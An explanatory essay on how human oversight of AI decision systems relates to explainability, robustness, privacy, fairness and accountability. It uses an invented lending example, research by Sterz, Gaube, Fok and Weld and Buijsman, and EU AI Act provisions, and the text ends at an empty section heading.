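# How human oversight of AI interacts with explainability, robustness, privacy, fairness and accountability

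## Human oversight and the other qualities asked of trustworthy AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system while it is in use and intervene to reduce the risks it creates. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for it, usually along with explainable decisions, robust and secure systems, protection of personal data, fair treatment, and someone who is accountable for the outcome. Lawmakers and expert groups tend to list these requirements separately, but each affects the others. For example, a person who checks a system's decisions needs information about them, may have to read personal data to get it, and can correct a mistake or introduce one.

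Human oversight of machines is older than today's AI, and engineers and psychologists have studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and factories. Its place in law and policy has since grown. The policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit fully automated decisions and to preserve human discretion, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Green was also among the critics of human oversight, seeing little evidence that people and AI systems reliably decide better together than either does alone.

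### What overseers do

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. By "deliberate" they mean that an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. An overseer may also be the system's user, as when a radiologist works with a diagnostic tool and corrects its errors.

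On this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of ambition. The most modest is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, because the overseer must spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them by replacing or cancelling them. The most demanding is synergy, where overseers correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, well enough that people and system together outperform either alone.

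Human reviewers can detect an AI system's errors without producing synergy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to approve or refuse 10,000 loan applications a month, and it gets 500 of them wrong. The lender then hires reviewers to check every decision before it goes out. They catch 40% of the wrong decisions (200 of 500) and wrongly reverse 3% of the right ones (285 of 9,500). Applicants now receive 585 wrong decisions a month instead of 500. The total rises because there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so reversing even 3% of the right ones adds more errors than the reviewers catch.

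All of these numbers are made up, and the example simplifies real lending by assuming that somebody can establish which decisions were wrong. A real lender finds out when a borrower defaults, but it rarely learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

### Single cases and whole systems

The lender's reviewers do case review, which means looking at single outputs before, or soon after, those outputs take effect. System-level monitoring is the oversight of patterns across many outputs, such as error rates or drift in the kind of decision a system makes. For example, an analyst who compares this month's refusals with last month's may notice that refusals in one region have doubled, which a reviewer with one file open could not see.

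Another pair of terms distinguishes whether or not a person must act before a decision takes effect. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, summarises a talk on these terms by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. She linked "human in the loop" to human approval of the system's output, and "human on the loop" to monitoring with the possibility of intervening. The monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples, and it may be a standing duty or begin only when an affected person asks for it.

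Sources define human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop differently. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a self-assessment checklist published in 2020 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of European Commission advisers, defines human-in-the-loop as the *capability* to intervene in every decision cycle. If the lender's staff could stop any decision but let nearly all of them through without looking at them, the human would be in the loop by ALTAI's definition but on the loop by Lauber-Rönsberg's. ALTAI's human-on-the-loop covers intervention during design as well as monitoring in operation. The checklist adds a further term, human-in-command, for the power to decide when and how to use the system, including whether to use it at all.

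The two pairs of terms also don't correspond exactly. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of human-on-the-loop oversight in which a remote operator monitors an autonomous vehicle and acts only in an emergency. This operator is on the loop, but watches a single vehicle's behaviour as it happens rather than statistics about a fleet.

Gaube and colleagues set out a framework from the Dagstuhl seminar that sorts oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on a particular patient. Systemic oversight covers many outputs and leads to retraining, redesign or changes in how an organisation uses the system. For example, a designer might monitor a diagnostic model for drift. Compliance oversight enforces legal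 and contractual duties, as when a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. Information passes between the layers. At the lender, a reviewer who keeps seeing the same odd refusal can flag it to the analyst, who can check whether it recurs and ask the developer for a fix.

Sterz and colleagues, including Langer, define oversight more narrowly, as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. Their definition excludes monitoring system performance and making engineering decisions, even when the same person also does those jobs. This keeps oversight distinct from ordinary quality control, but it leaves out the one person at the lender who could discover that review has raised the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 585. Reviewers see only individual files, so they can't see the total unless someone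 adds up the results. The wider definition, which counts both case review and system-level monitoring as oversight, fits the problem better.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues ask what has to be true of an overseer for risks to fall, and arrive at four conditions.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The means they need depend on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the developer. Overseers only appear to have causal power if the stop button does not work or their organisation ignores them by default.

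Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong in this case, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect. Gaube and colleagues divide the monitoring side of this into three requirements, each of which can fail separately. The overseer must have the right information, notice the relevant cue in it, and interpret the cue correctly. For example, one loan reviewer may have no payslip, another may have the payslip on screen but miss that it is two years old, and a third may see the date but wrongly think it does not matter.

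Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes paying attention throughout. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. So little happens in that job that any normal person's mind would wander, so the job is to blame for the lapse.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. An employer can undermine that motivation without meaning to. For example, a lender that pays its reviewers per file gives them a reason to agree with the system, since agreeing is quicker than investigating.

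The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer who has no power to reverse a decision, or no means of knowing that it was wrong, is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. An organisation can still blame the reviewer when things go wrong, and Gaube and colleagues warn that such poorly designed oversight also creates an illusion of control.

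The conditions are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. Sterz and colleagues count epistemic access as sufficient when overseers know enough to achieve their objectives, but often only the results show whether they do. The lender's reviewers might have full files, good training and the authority to reverse any decision, and still produce 585 wrong decisions. By this account, at least one condition would then not have been met, most likely epistemic access, but finding that out would require measurement.

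Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking, is a common failure of oversight. It can lead an overseer who has formal power and good information to use neither. People can also make the opposite mistake, overriding correct outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

### The other qualities

An explanation is information about why a system gave an output, and explainability is the ability of a system, or of the tools around it, to provide that information. If a system rejects a loan application, "the applicant's debts are high relative to income" is an explanation. Knowing that the system is right 95% of the time does not explain the rejection, though it may be more useful to a reviewer. Transparency is a broader term that covers both kinds of information, as well as disclosure that an AI system is involved.

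Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built for. The difference can be accidental, as with distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differs from its training data. If the lender's system was trained on applications from years of low interest rates, a rise in rates shifts the distribution. The difference can also be deliberate, as when applicants learn to word their forms in ways the system favours.

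Security means protecting a system, its data and its controls against attack. It overlaps with robustness when the attacker works through the inputs. The High-Level Expert Group on AI lists data poisoning (manipulating training data) and model evasion (crafting inputs so that the system classifies them as the attacker wishes). Security also covers matters that have little to do with model performance, such as who can log in to the reviewers' software.

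Privacy means protecting information about the people whose data trained the system and the people it makes decisions about. Fairness means that bias does not lead the system to treat some people or groups worse without justification. Accountability means that it is clear who is responsible for the system's decisions, that they have to answer for them, and that there are ways to remedy harmful consequences.

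### Three lists of requirements

The High-Level Expert Group on AI listed seven requirements in its 2019 ethics guidelines, starting with human agency and oversight, and built its checklist around them. The US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), listed its own characteristics of trustworthy AI in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set binding rules on many of the same topics for high-risk systems.

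| Quality | Expert group, 2019 | NIST, 2023 | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | Not among the characteristics | Article 14 |
| Explainability | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent | Article 13 |
| Robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe | Article 15 |
| Security | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Article 15 |
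| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Mainly separate data protection law |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Article 10, on data and bias |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Duties of providers and deployers |

The expert group's remaining requirement, societal and environmental well-being, has no direct counterpart in the other two columns. The first row also has a gap, because NIST's list describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system and does not include human oversight. The framework instead lists oversight among the processes that an organisation should define and document.

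### Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use, so the bank would fall under these rules if it operated in the EU.

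Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy and the arrangements for human oversight. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that "persist despite the application of other requirements", according to the second paragraph, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*. Oversight therefore addresses the risks that remain after the other safeguards have been applied. As Lauber-Rönsberg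 told the Dagstuhl seminar, the measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, and the overseer must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. The provider identifies the measures and either builds them into the system or leaves them for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Those people may be employees who use the system in their own work, or outsiders.

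None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for uses such as credit scoring on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators said they delayed the articles because the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

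The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private lender that started using its system in 2027 and never significantly changed its design could therefore keep using it without Article 14 ever applying.

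### An activity among properties

Robustness and explainability are properties of a system, so an engineer can test for them before anyone uses it, and they stay roughly the same from one customer to another. Oversight, however, is something people do, and two banks that buy the same system with the same override button can oversee it very differently if one gives its reviewers twenty minutes per file and the other gives them two minutes.

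The line between the qualities of a system and the conduct of people is not perfectly clean. Accountability belongs to organisations more than to software, and privacy depends on what staff do with data as well as on how a system stores it. Oversight also has a technical side. A passage in the preamble to the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, refers to built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override, and to a system that responds to its human operator. These features make it possible to oversee a system, but a provider cannot certify in advance that anyone will oversee it well.

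It therefore makes sense to ask how oversight depends on each of the other qualities and how it affects them. The four possible relations require different evidence.

A quality is a *precondition* of oversight if oversight cannot work without it, so one clear case of effective oversight without that quality is enough to refute the claim. A quality *supports* oversight if it makes oversight more likely to succeed but overseers can manage without it, which can be established by comparing overseers who have it with overseers who do not. The literature on explainability includes both kinds of claim. Gaube and colleagues write that transparency, including explainability and information about uncertainty, "may be prerequisites for effective oversight", while Sterz and colleagues more cautiously call explainability measures one arguable way to improve epistemic access.

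Two things are *substitutes* if more of one reduces the need for the other. If the lender's system made 5 mistakes a month instead of 500, reviewers would have far less to catch, and at the same 3% rate of wrongful reversals, their review would do far more harm than good. Substitution can also tempt organisations to add a reviewer instead of improving the system, and critics of oversight worry that this legitimises flawed systems.

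Finally, two qualities can *conflict*, so that more of one means less of the other. A reviewer judging whether a refusal was sound may need to read the applicant's bank statements, which would improve oversight of the decision but reduce the applicant's privacy. The same two qualities can relate differently depending on the form of oversight. Case review requires someone to read individual files, whereas an analyst who tracks the lender's monthly refusal rates may need only the totals.

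## Does oversight depend on explanations? The argument and its premises

The claim that oversight cannot work without explanations usually rests on an argument of this kind:

1. To oversee an AI system effectively, a person must be able to tell when its output is wrong.
2. A person can tell this only by knowing why the system gave the output.
3. Explanations supply that knowledge.
4. Effective oversight therefore requires explanations.

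The argument fits the way people check one another's work. A manager who doubts a loan officer's refusal asks for the reasons and reverses the decision if they are bad.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion needs a stronger third step, that *only* explanations supply the knowledge. This is true almost by definition, since any information that supplied it would count as an explanation. But the explanations that engineers can produce today may not give overseers that knowledge. If they don't, and the other premises hold, nobody can effectively oversee an opaque system, meaning one whose outputs people can't account for even when they can inspect every calculation. Adding an explanation tool would not help, and the argument would then be a reason to keep such systems out of important decisions.

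### What counts as a wrong output

Some kinds of oversight do not require anyone to recognise individual errors. A lender's analyst, for example, can notice that loan refusals have doubled in one region without knowing which of them were wrong. Someone who reviews single decisions does seem to need to recognise errors, but it is less clear what counts as an error when the output is a forecast.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applications with identical details. An AI system predicts that neither borrower is likely to default, but one does. Under what Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, which judges reliance by whether the system's output proved correct, a reviewer who accepted both predictions relied on the system appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, despite having the same information about both. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded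 reliance, under which a person should accept the system's recommendation when it can be expected to outperform their own judgment. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time should, when unsure, accept the answer of a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

On this view, reviewers cannot catch some of the lender's 500 wrong decisions, however good the explanation, because all the available facts supported those decisions. Reviewers need to be able to tell when they are likely to judge better than the system.

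### Checking the answer directly

People can often check an answer without knowing how anyone arrived at it. In Fok and Weld's example, a system reports that a maze has a way through and draws the path. A viewer can trace the path and confirm that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. They compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast. Their central claim is that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the system's recommendation.

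Fok and Weld count the drawn path as an explanation, but it is better described as evidence for the answer. A person could use the path to check the answer just as well if the system had found the route by working backwards from the exit, or by luck. This is a counterexample to the premise that spotting errors requires knowing why the system gave its output.

Fok and Weld also calculate how much such checks can help, even when an AI system is usually wrong. In their hypothetical task, each image has 1,000 possible labels, and the system picks the right one only 10% of the time but supplies evidence that lets people recognise when it is right. Avery, who labels 80% of images correctly without help, accepts the system's label when it is right and otherwise works alone. This raises Avery's expected score to 82%, which is 10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%. Blake, who labels 50% correctly alone,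 reaches 55% in the same way.

Most tasks are harder to check than a maze, and even a maze allows only a partial check. A path that crosses a wall shows that the system's route fails, but another route may still work. A path to the recommended exit also does little to show that it is the nearest of three, because the viewer would still have to find the routes to the other two. The same style of explanation, such as highlighting text, can also work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But a film review with highlighted praise may still be negative, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

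A loan decision falls between these cases. The lender's reviewers can compare the income in the file with a payslip, redo the arithmetic and see whether the system followed the lender's rules. But they can't directly check the system's forecast of whether the applicant will repay, because the outcome isn't known yet.

### Relying on a track record

People can also judge an output by how often the system has been right before. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out several versions of this position before arguing against it. In one, Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine should not put explainability ahead of accuracy where doctors don't know the underlying causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. If a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic system because it is easier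 to understand, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed.

Another version is the "computational reliabilism" of Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who hold that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. They require more than a good test score. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might test well, but it would fail their standard because expert knowledge gives no reason to treat facial structure as a sign of criminality.

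An overall track record does not help a reviewer pick out the bad outputs. If the reviewer knows only that the system is usually the better judge, the sensible policy is to accept every output. Fok and Weld point out that the reviewer and the system together then cannot outperform the system alone. A record of where the system tends to fail is more useful. For example, experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure tends to fail in snowy landscapes, so they can override it there and leave it on elsewhere without an explanation of any particular exposure.

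The lender could apply the same idea. Suppose an audit found that 300 of the system's 500 monthly errors fell among the 1,000 applications from self-employed people. If reviewers checked only those applications, with the same skill as before, they would catch 40% of the 300 errors (120) and wrongly reverse 3% of the 700 right decisions (21). Without anyone explaining any of the system's outputs, the monthly total of wrong decisions would fall from 500 to 401, whereas reviewing every application raised it to 585.

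But someone would have to find out where the errors were, which is hard for a lender because refused loans have no repayment record. Hospitals can often confirm later whether a patient had the disease, so London's argument is stronger for diagnosis than for lending. A record of past errors also goes out of date when conditions change, as they would for the lender if interest rates rose.

### Confidence scores and alerts

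Signals from the system can also show an overseer where to look without giving reasons for its outputs. A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right, and an anomaly alert flags a case unlike those the system can handle.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends such signals in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In its example, a system that assesses welfare claims should alert a member of staff when a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared, and hand over the case if necessary.

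These signals can fail along with the system that produces them. The EDPS cautions that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own competence. A system that detects high uncertainty may still carry on if its designers did not build in a way to hand over the decision. After a rise in interest rates, the lender's system could give high confidence scores to wrong predictions about thousands of applicants. The scores would be useful only if someone kept comparing them with loan outcomes.

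### Four explanations of one refusal

Overseers can find errors in these other ways, so oversight in general does not require explanations. Explanations may still help, and how much they help depends on the kind of explanation and on what the overseer is trying to do.

Suppose an applicant asks the lender for €8,000. The system estimates an 18% chance of default, and the lender refuses the loan because its limit is 15%. The table shows four kinds of explanation for the refusal, again with invented numbers.

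| Kind of explanation | What it would show here | What an overseer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-model description | The system weighs debts, income, time in the current job and missed payments, and debts count most | Compare the system's general behaviour with the lender's policy |
| Feature attribution | Debts added 6 points to the estimate and a short time in the job added 5, while income took off 2 | Decide which entries in the file to check first |
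| Counterfactual | With €4,000 less debt, the applicant would have received the loan | Find out whether a particular fact changes the result |
| Similar cases | Of the ten past borrowers most like this one, two defaulted | Judge whether the comparison suits this applicant |

A whole-model description, also called a global explanation, mainly helps people who monitor the system as a whole. An analyst could see that the system penalises people who have recently changed jobs and ask whether the lender intends that. If the system is a short list of rules or a small decision tree, the description can be exact. The EDPS sees clear advantages in such models for tasks like credit scoring, where reviewers often have no natural baseline for judging a decision. Buijsman notes that empirical studies have found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

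Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs that led to it. In SHAP, a widely used method, the contributions add up to the difference between this output and the average one. If the average applicant's estimated risk is 9%, contributions of 6, 5 and −2 points bring this applicant's to 18%. Suppose the file lists the applicant's time in the job as six months, but the employer's letter lists it as six years. A reviewer who reads everything might find the typing error anyway, but one who sees that time in the job added 5 points knows to look there first.

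To correct the estimate, the reviewer needs to run the system again with the right figure. Subtracting those 5 points isn't reliable, because the effect of one input may depend on the others. If the new estimate is 12%, the applicant should get the loan under the lender's own rule. This second run is also a counterfactual test, since it changes one fact and leaves the rest alone. An analyst could use the same technique to check whether changing only an applicant's postcode turns a refusal into an approval, which would be a reason to investigate the system for unfairness. A counterfactual can also show the applicant what to change before applying again.

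Similar cases let a reviewer use information the system lacks. For example, the ten past borrowers may have had the same debts and income as the applicant, but perhaps none had a signed contract for a better-paid job. However, the comparison leaves out people the lender turned away.

The four explanations help a reviewer find a wrong fact, a questionable rule or a poor comparison, but none of them shows that the applicant really has an 18% chance of defaulting. If the system has the facts right and follows the lender's policy but forecasts badly, all four could still look reasonable.

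### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to its reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, particularly for complex systems, because methods such as SHAP and LIME (another attribution method) analyse the system from outside and only approximate how it produces its outputs. For example, an attribution might show debts as the main reason for a loan refusal when the postcode mattered more. A reviewer would have no reason to suspect this, because a lender ought to consider debts.

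A faithful explanation can also mislead, and Fok and Weld describe two ways this happens. The system may reach a wrong answer for a credible reason, so the explanation makes the error harder to see. It may also reach the right answer for a bad reason, which may lead the reviewer to reject a correct output. A reviewer who avoids that mistake still has to work out the answer from scratch and saves no time. Sometimes the flaw is obvious, as when a system that looks for lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such cases are rare.

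They even argue that, for a single isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often arrive at an answer by intuition and construct a justification afterwards. The justification is unfaithful because it doesn't describe how they got there, but it may still let someone else check the answer. Conversely, a list of every numerical weight in a large model would be faithful but of no practical use to a loan reviewer.

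This argument is persuasive for a reviewer checking whether one answer is right, but not for an analyst who wants to know what the system is doing, because an unfaithful explanation would lead the analyst to investigate the wrong problem. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug or audit a system.

The EDPS raises a further problem that affects even faithful explanations. Explanation tools typically clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that a system has met a case it is not equipped to handle, which is when oversight matters most. If the lender's system treats a farmer's seasonal income as a series of job losses, an attribution might list "unstable employment" as the main factor. This would be faithful to the system's calculation and look sensible to a hurried reviewer, but it would not show that the system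 had learned from almost no farmers. The EDPS warns that coherent explanations can give users false confidence and even lend legitimacy to a flawed system. It still recommends that automated decisions be explainable, so its objection is to relying on explanations alone.

Buijsman defends the value of explanations differently. In several studies, seeing the output of current explanation tools did not make people better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. Most philosophical accounts hold that grasping an explanation of something helps a person predict it, so Buijsman concludes that the tools are failing to make the systems less opaque. If so, we can learn little from the tools' disappointing results in decision-making experiments about how overseers would perform if they really understood the system. This is a fair defence of understanding, but it gives up the premise that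 explanations supply the knowledge overseers need, at least for the explanations available now.

### Can good oversight reduce the need for explanations?

Conversely, good oversight might make explanations less necessary. In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy, asked a panel of 30 experts from universities, companies and other organisations whether they agreed with the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*, 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

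Many of them described oversight and explainability as complementary. Linda Leopold of the clothing company H&M Group said that effective oversight relies on explainability, and Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that without it the human becomes a rubber stamp. Others had doubts about explainability. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank wanted people to specify what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy" because the systems have become so complex.

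People with doubts of this sort did not necessarily support the statement. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said that explainability is sometimes impossible and that strong oversight and expertise are then critical, but that oversight does not remove the need for explainability.

The result records expert opinion and provides no evidence that explanations make overseers more effective. The statement also combined two needs that can exist independently. An overseer may need an explanation to find errors, and an applicant may need one to understand and challenge a refusal. A panellist concerned only about applicants would have had good reason to disagree with the statement, even if they believed that overseers could manage well without explanations. The article's own advice on system design includes several measures that do not explain outputs, such as confidence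 scores, flags for escalation, and comparing how often people reject the system's outputs in practice and in testing.

Overseers can therefore sometimes rely on their own assessment instead of an explanation. A reviewer who has the original documents and enough time to assess an application independently has less need for an account of the system's reasoning. The applicant still needs reasons, but a reviewer who has made a real decision can supply them.

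### Buijsman's case for explaining the decision

Buijsman agrees with the defenders of accuracy that outcomes matter, but argues that a system's accuracy is weak evidence about outcomes when people use its outputs to make the final decision. Experiments have found that people using an accurate system can follow it too readily or ignore it too often, so their decisions may not be as accurate as its outputs.

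Explanations also matter after the decision. A refused applicant may accept every fact in the file but object to how the system weighed them, and undisclosed reasoning is hard to argue against. One proposal would let people suggest a different dividing line between approvals and refusals, which the organisation would then test against the system's own. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's existing line runs. Opaque systems also make it harder for developers to prevent a mistake from recurring. When Tesla's driving software classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but subtler errors are harder to diagnose from outputs alone.

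Buijsman adds procedural reasons for explanations, which would apply even if explanations had no effect on the quality of decisions. He draws on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy. They need to understand the rules that govern them so that they can pursue their goals and challenge unfair treatment. He also cites Seth Lazar, who holds that explanations help make the exercise of power legitimate. An organisation can meet part of this demand for explanation by publishing a system's purpose, error rates and known biases. This would help the public object to the system as a whole, but would be less useful to someone who wants to know why they were refused a loan.

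These arguments appear to rule out opaque systems for important decisions, since current tools cannot explain such systems properly. Buijsman avoids that conclusion by requiring that people be able to explain the *decision*, but not necessarily the system. Organisations can therefore still use an opaque system for other work, but they should avoid using one whose output is more or less the decision itself, with a person only checking it.

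He offers three examples. A system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, proposes hypotheses and further tests but does not recommend a diagnosis, so doctors can use the test results to justify their conclusions. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each mammogram independently, and the patient had further tests if either raised a concern. This saved work and found more cancers. At a health insurer, a system pays out claims that score above a threshold and passes the rest to employees, who evaluate them without its help. Any rejected claimant can therefore get an explanation from the person who made the decision.

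The lender could copy the insurer by letting the system approve the strongest applications and having staff decide the others without seeing the system's estimates. Refused applicants would receive a person's reasons, and staff would have no recommendation to accept too readily. But staff would no longer be overseeing the system, because they would be deciding the cases it had not approved themselves. Somebody else would have to check the automatic approvals, as the insurer does at regular intervals.

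Approvals also matter more in lending than in insurance. Buijsman says approved insurance claims need no mechanism for challenge, which is reasonable when the result is a payment, but a borrower whom the system wrongly approves may end up with a debt they can't repay. Staff may also guess that the applications they receive had low scores and treat them with suspicion, although the insurer tries to prevent this by presenting low-scoring claims as complicated cases that need human attention. Finally, the arrangement is only as good as the staff's own judgment. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite the difficulties of oversight and correction, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it, and only the procedural reasons would remain.

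### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act does not make oversight conditional on an explanation of every output. *Article 13* requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency so that deployers can interpret a system's output, but it does not prescribe a technique. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as one practice that can help providers comply.

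The fourth paragraph of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and intervene. Interpretation tools appear only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting output.

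Much of this list concerns knowledge that explanations of single outputs do not provide. A reviewer learns about the system's limitations more from test results and known failures than from an attribution for one refused loan. A provider that supplied attributions for every output but no information about where the system tends to fail would struggle to meet the requirement.

*Article 86*, from the same Commission text, gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit assessment. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in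 the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The text does not mention the system's internal workings. The lender might have to tell a refused applicant that a system estimated the risk of default, that a reviewer checked the estimate against the file, and that existing debts were the main reason for the refusal. This is close to Buijsman's idea of explaining the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for explanations that let consumers challenge decisions effectively, which could require more detail than a list of factors.

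The right does not cover AI systems used in critical infrastructure, EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, the right may have limited practical impact, partly because an equivalent right exists under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, but that was before the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable for high-risk systems.

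## What experiments show about explanations and error detection

Researchers test explanations by showing people a series of cases with an AI system's recommendations, adding explanations for some participants or some cases, and comparing the decisions. If explanations supply the knowledge an overseer needs, people who see them should catch more of the system's errors, but most experiments have not found this. The results need careful reading because an explanation can either help reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones or change how readily they object to any output, right or wrong.

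### Sensitivity and readiness to object

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding tumours on scans, separates these two effects. For the lender's reviewers, the signal is a wrong decision by the system. Their hit rate is the share of wrong decisions they reverse (40%), and their false alarm rate is the share of right decisions they reverse (3%).

The theory treats a reviewer's suspicion of each decision as a number. Wrong decisions arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap, since some right decisions look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold, known as the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion in the two groups. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, and the unit is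 one standard deviation, then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50% and −1.88 for 3%. The reviewers' d′ is therefore −0.25 − (−1.88), or 1.63. Reviewers who reversed right and wrong decisions at the same rate would have a d′ of 0, whatever that rate was.

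Suppose the lender adds a fluent explanation to every decision, and the reviewers accept more decisions without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their d′ stays at 1.63, so if their hit rate falls to 25%, their false alarm rate falls to about 1.1%. Suppose instead that the lender links every figure the system used to the payslip or bank statement it came from. The reviewers still reverse 3% of the right decisions, but their hit rate rises to 62%, which gives a d′ of 2.19.

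| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Errors caught | Right decisions reversed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 3% | 1.63 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Fluent explanation | 25% | 1.1% | 1.63 | 125 | 101 | 476 |
| Linked documents | 62% | 3% | 2.19 | 310 | 285 | 475 |

An experimenter who recorded only the last column would rate the two explanations as equally good, but reviewers missed 375 of the system's 500 errors with the fluent explanation and 190 with the linked documents. This difference would matter more if the system got worse. If a rise in interest rates doubled its errors to 1,000 and the reviewers' hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, applicants would receive about 846 wrong decisions with the fluent explanation and 650 with the linked documents.

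### Good and bad advice about antidepressants

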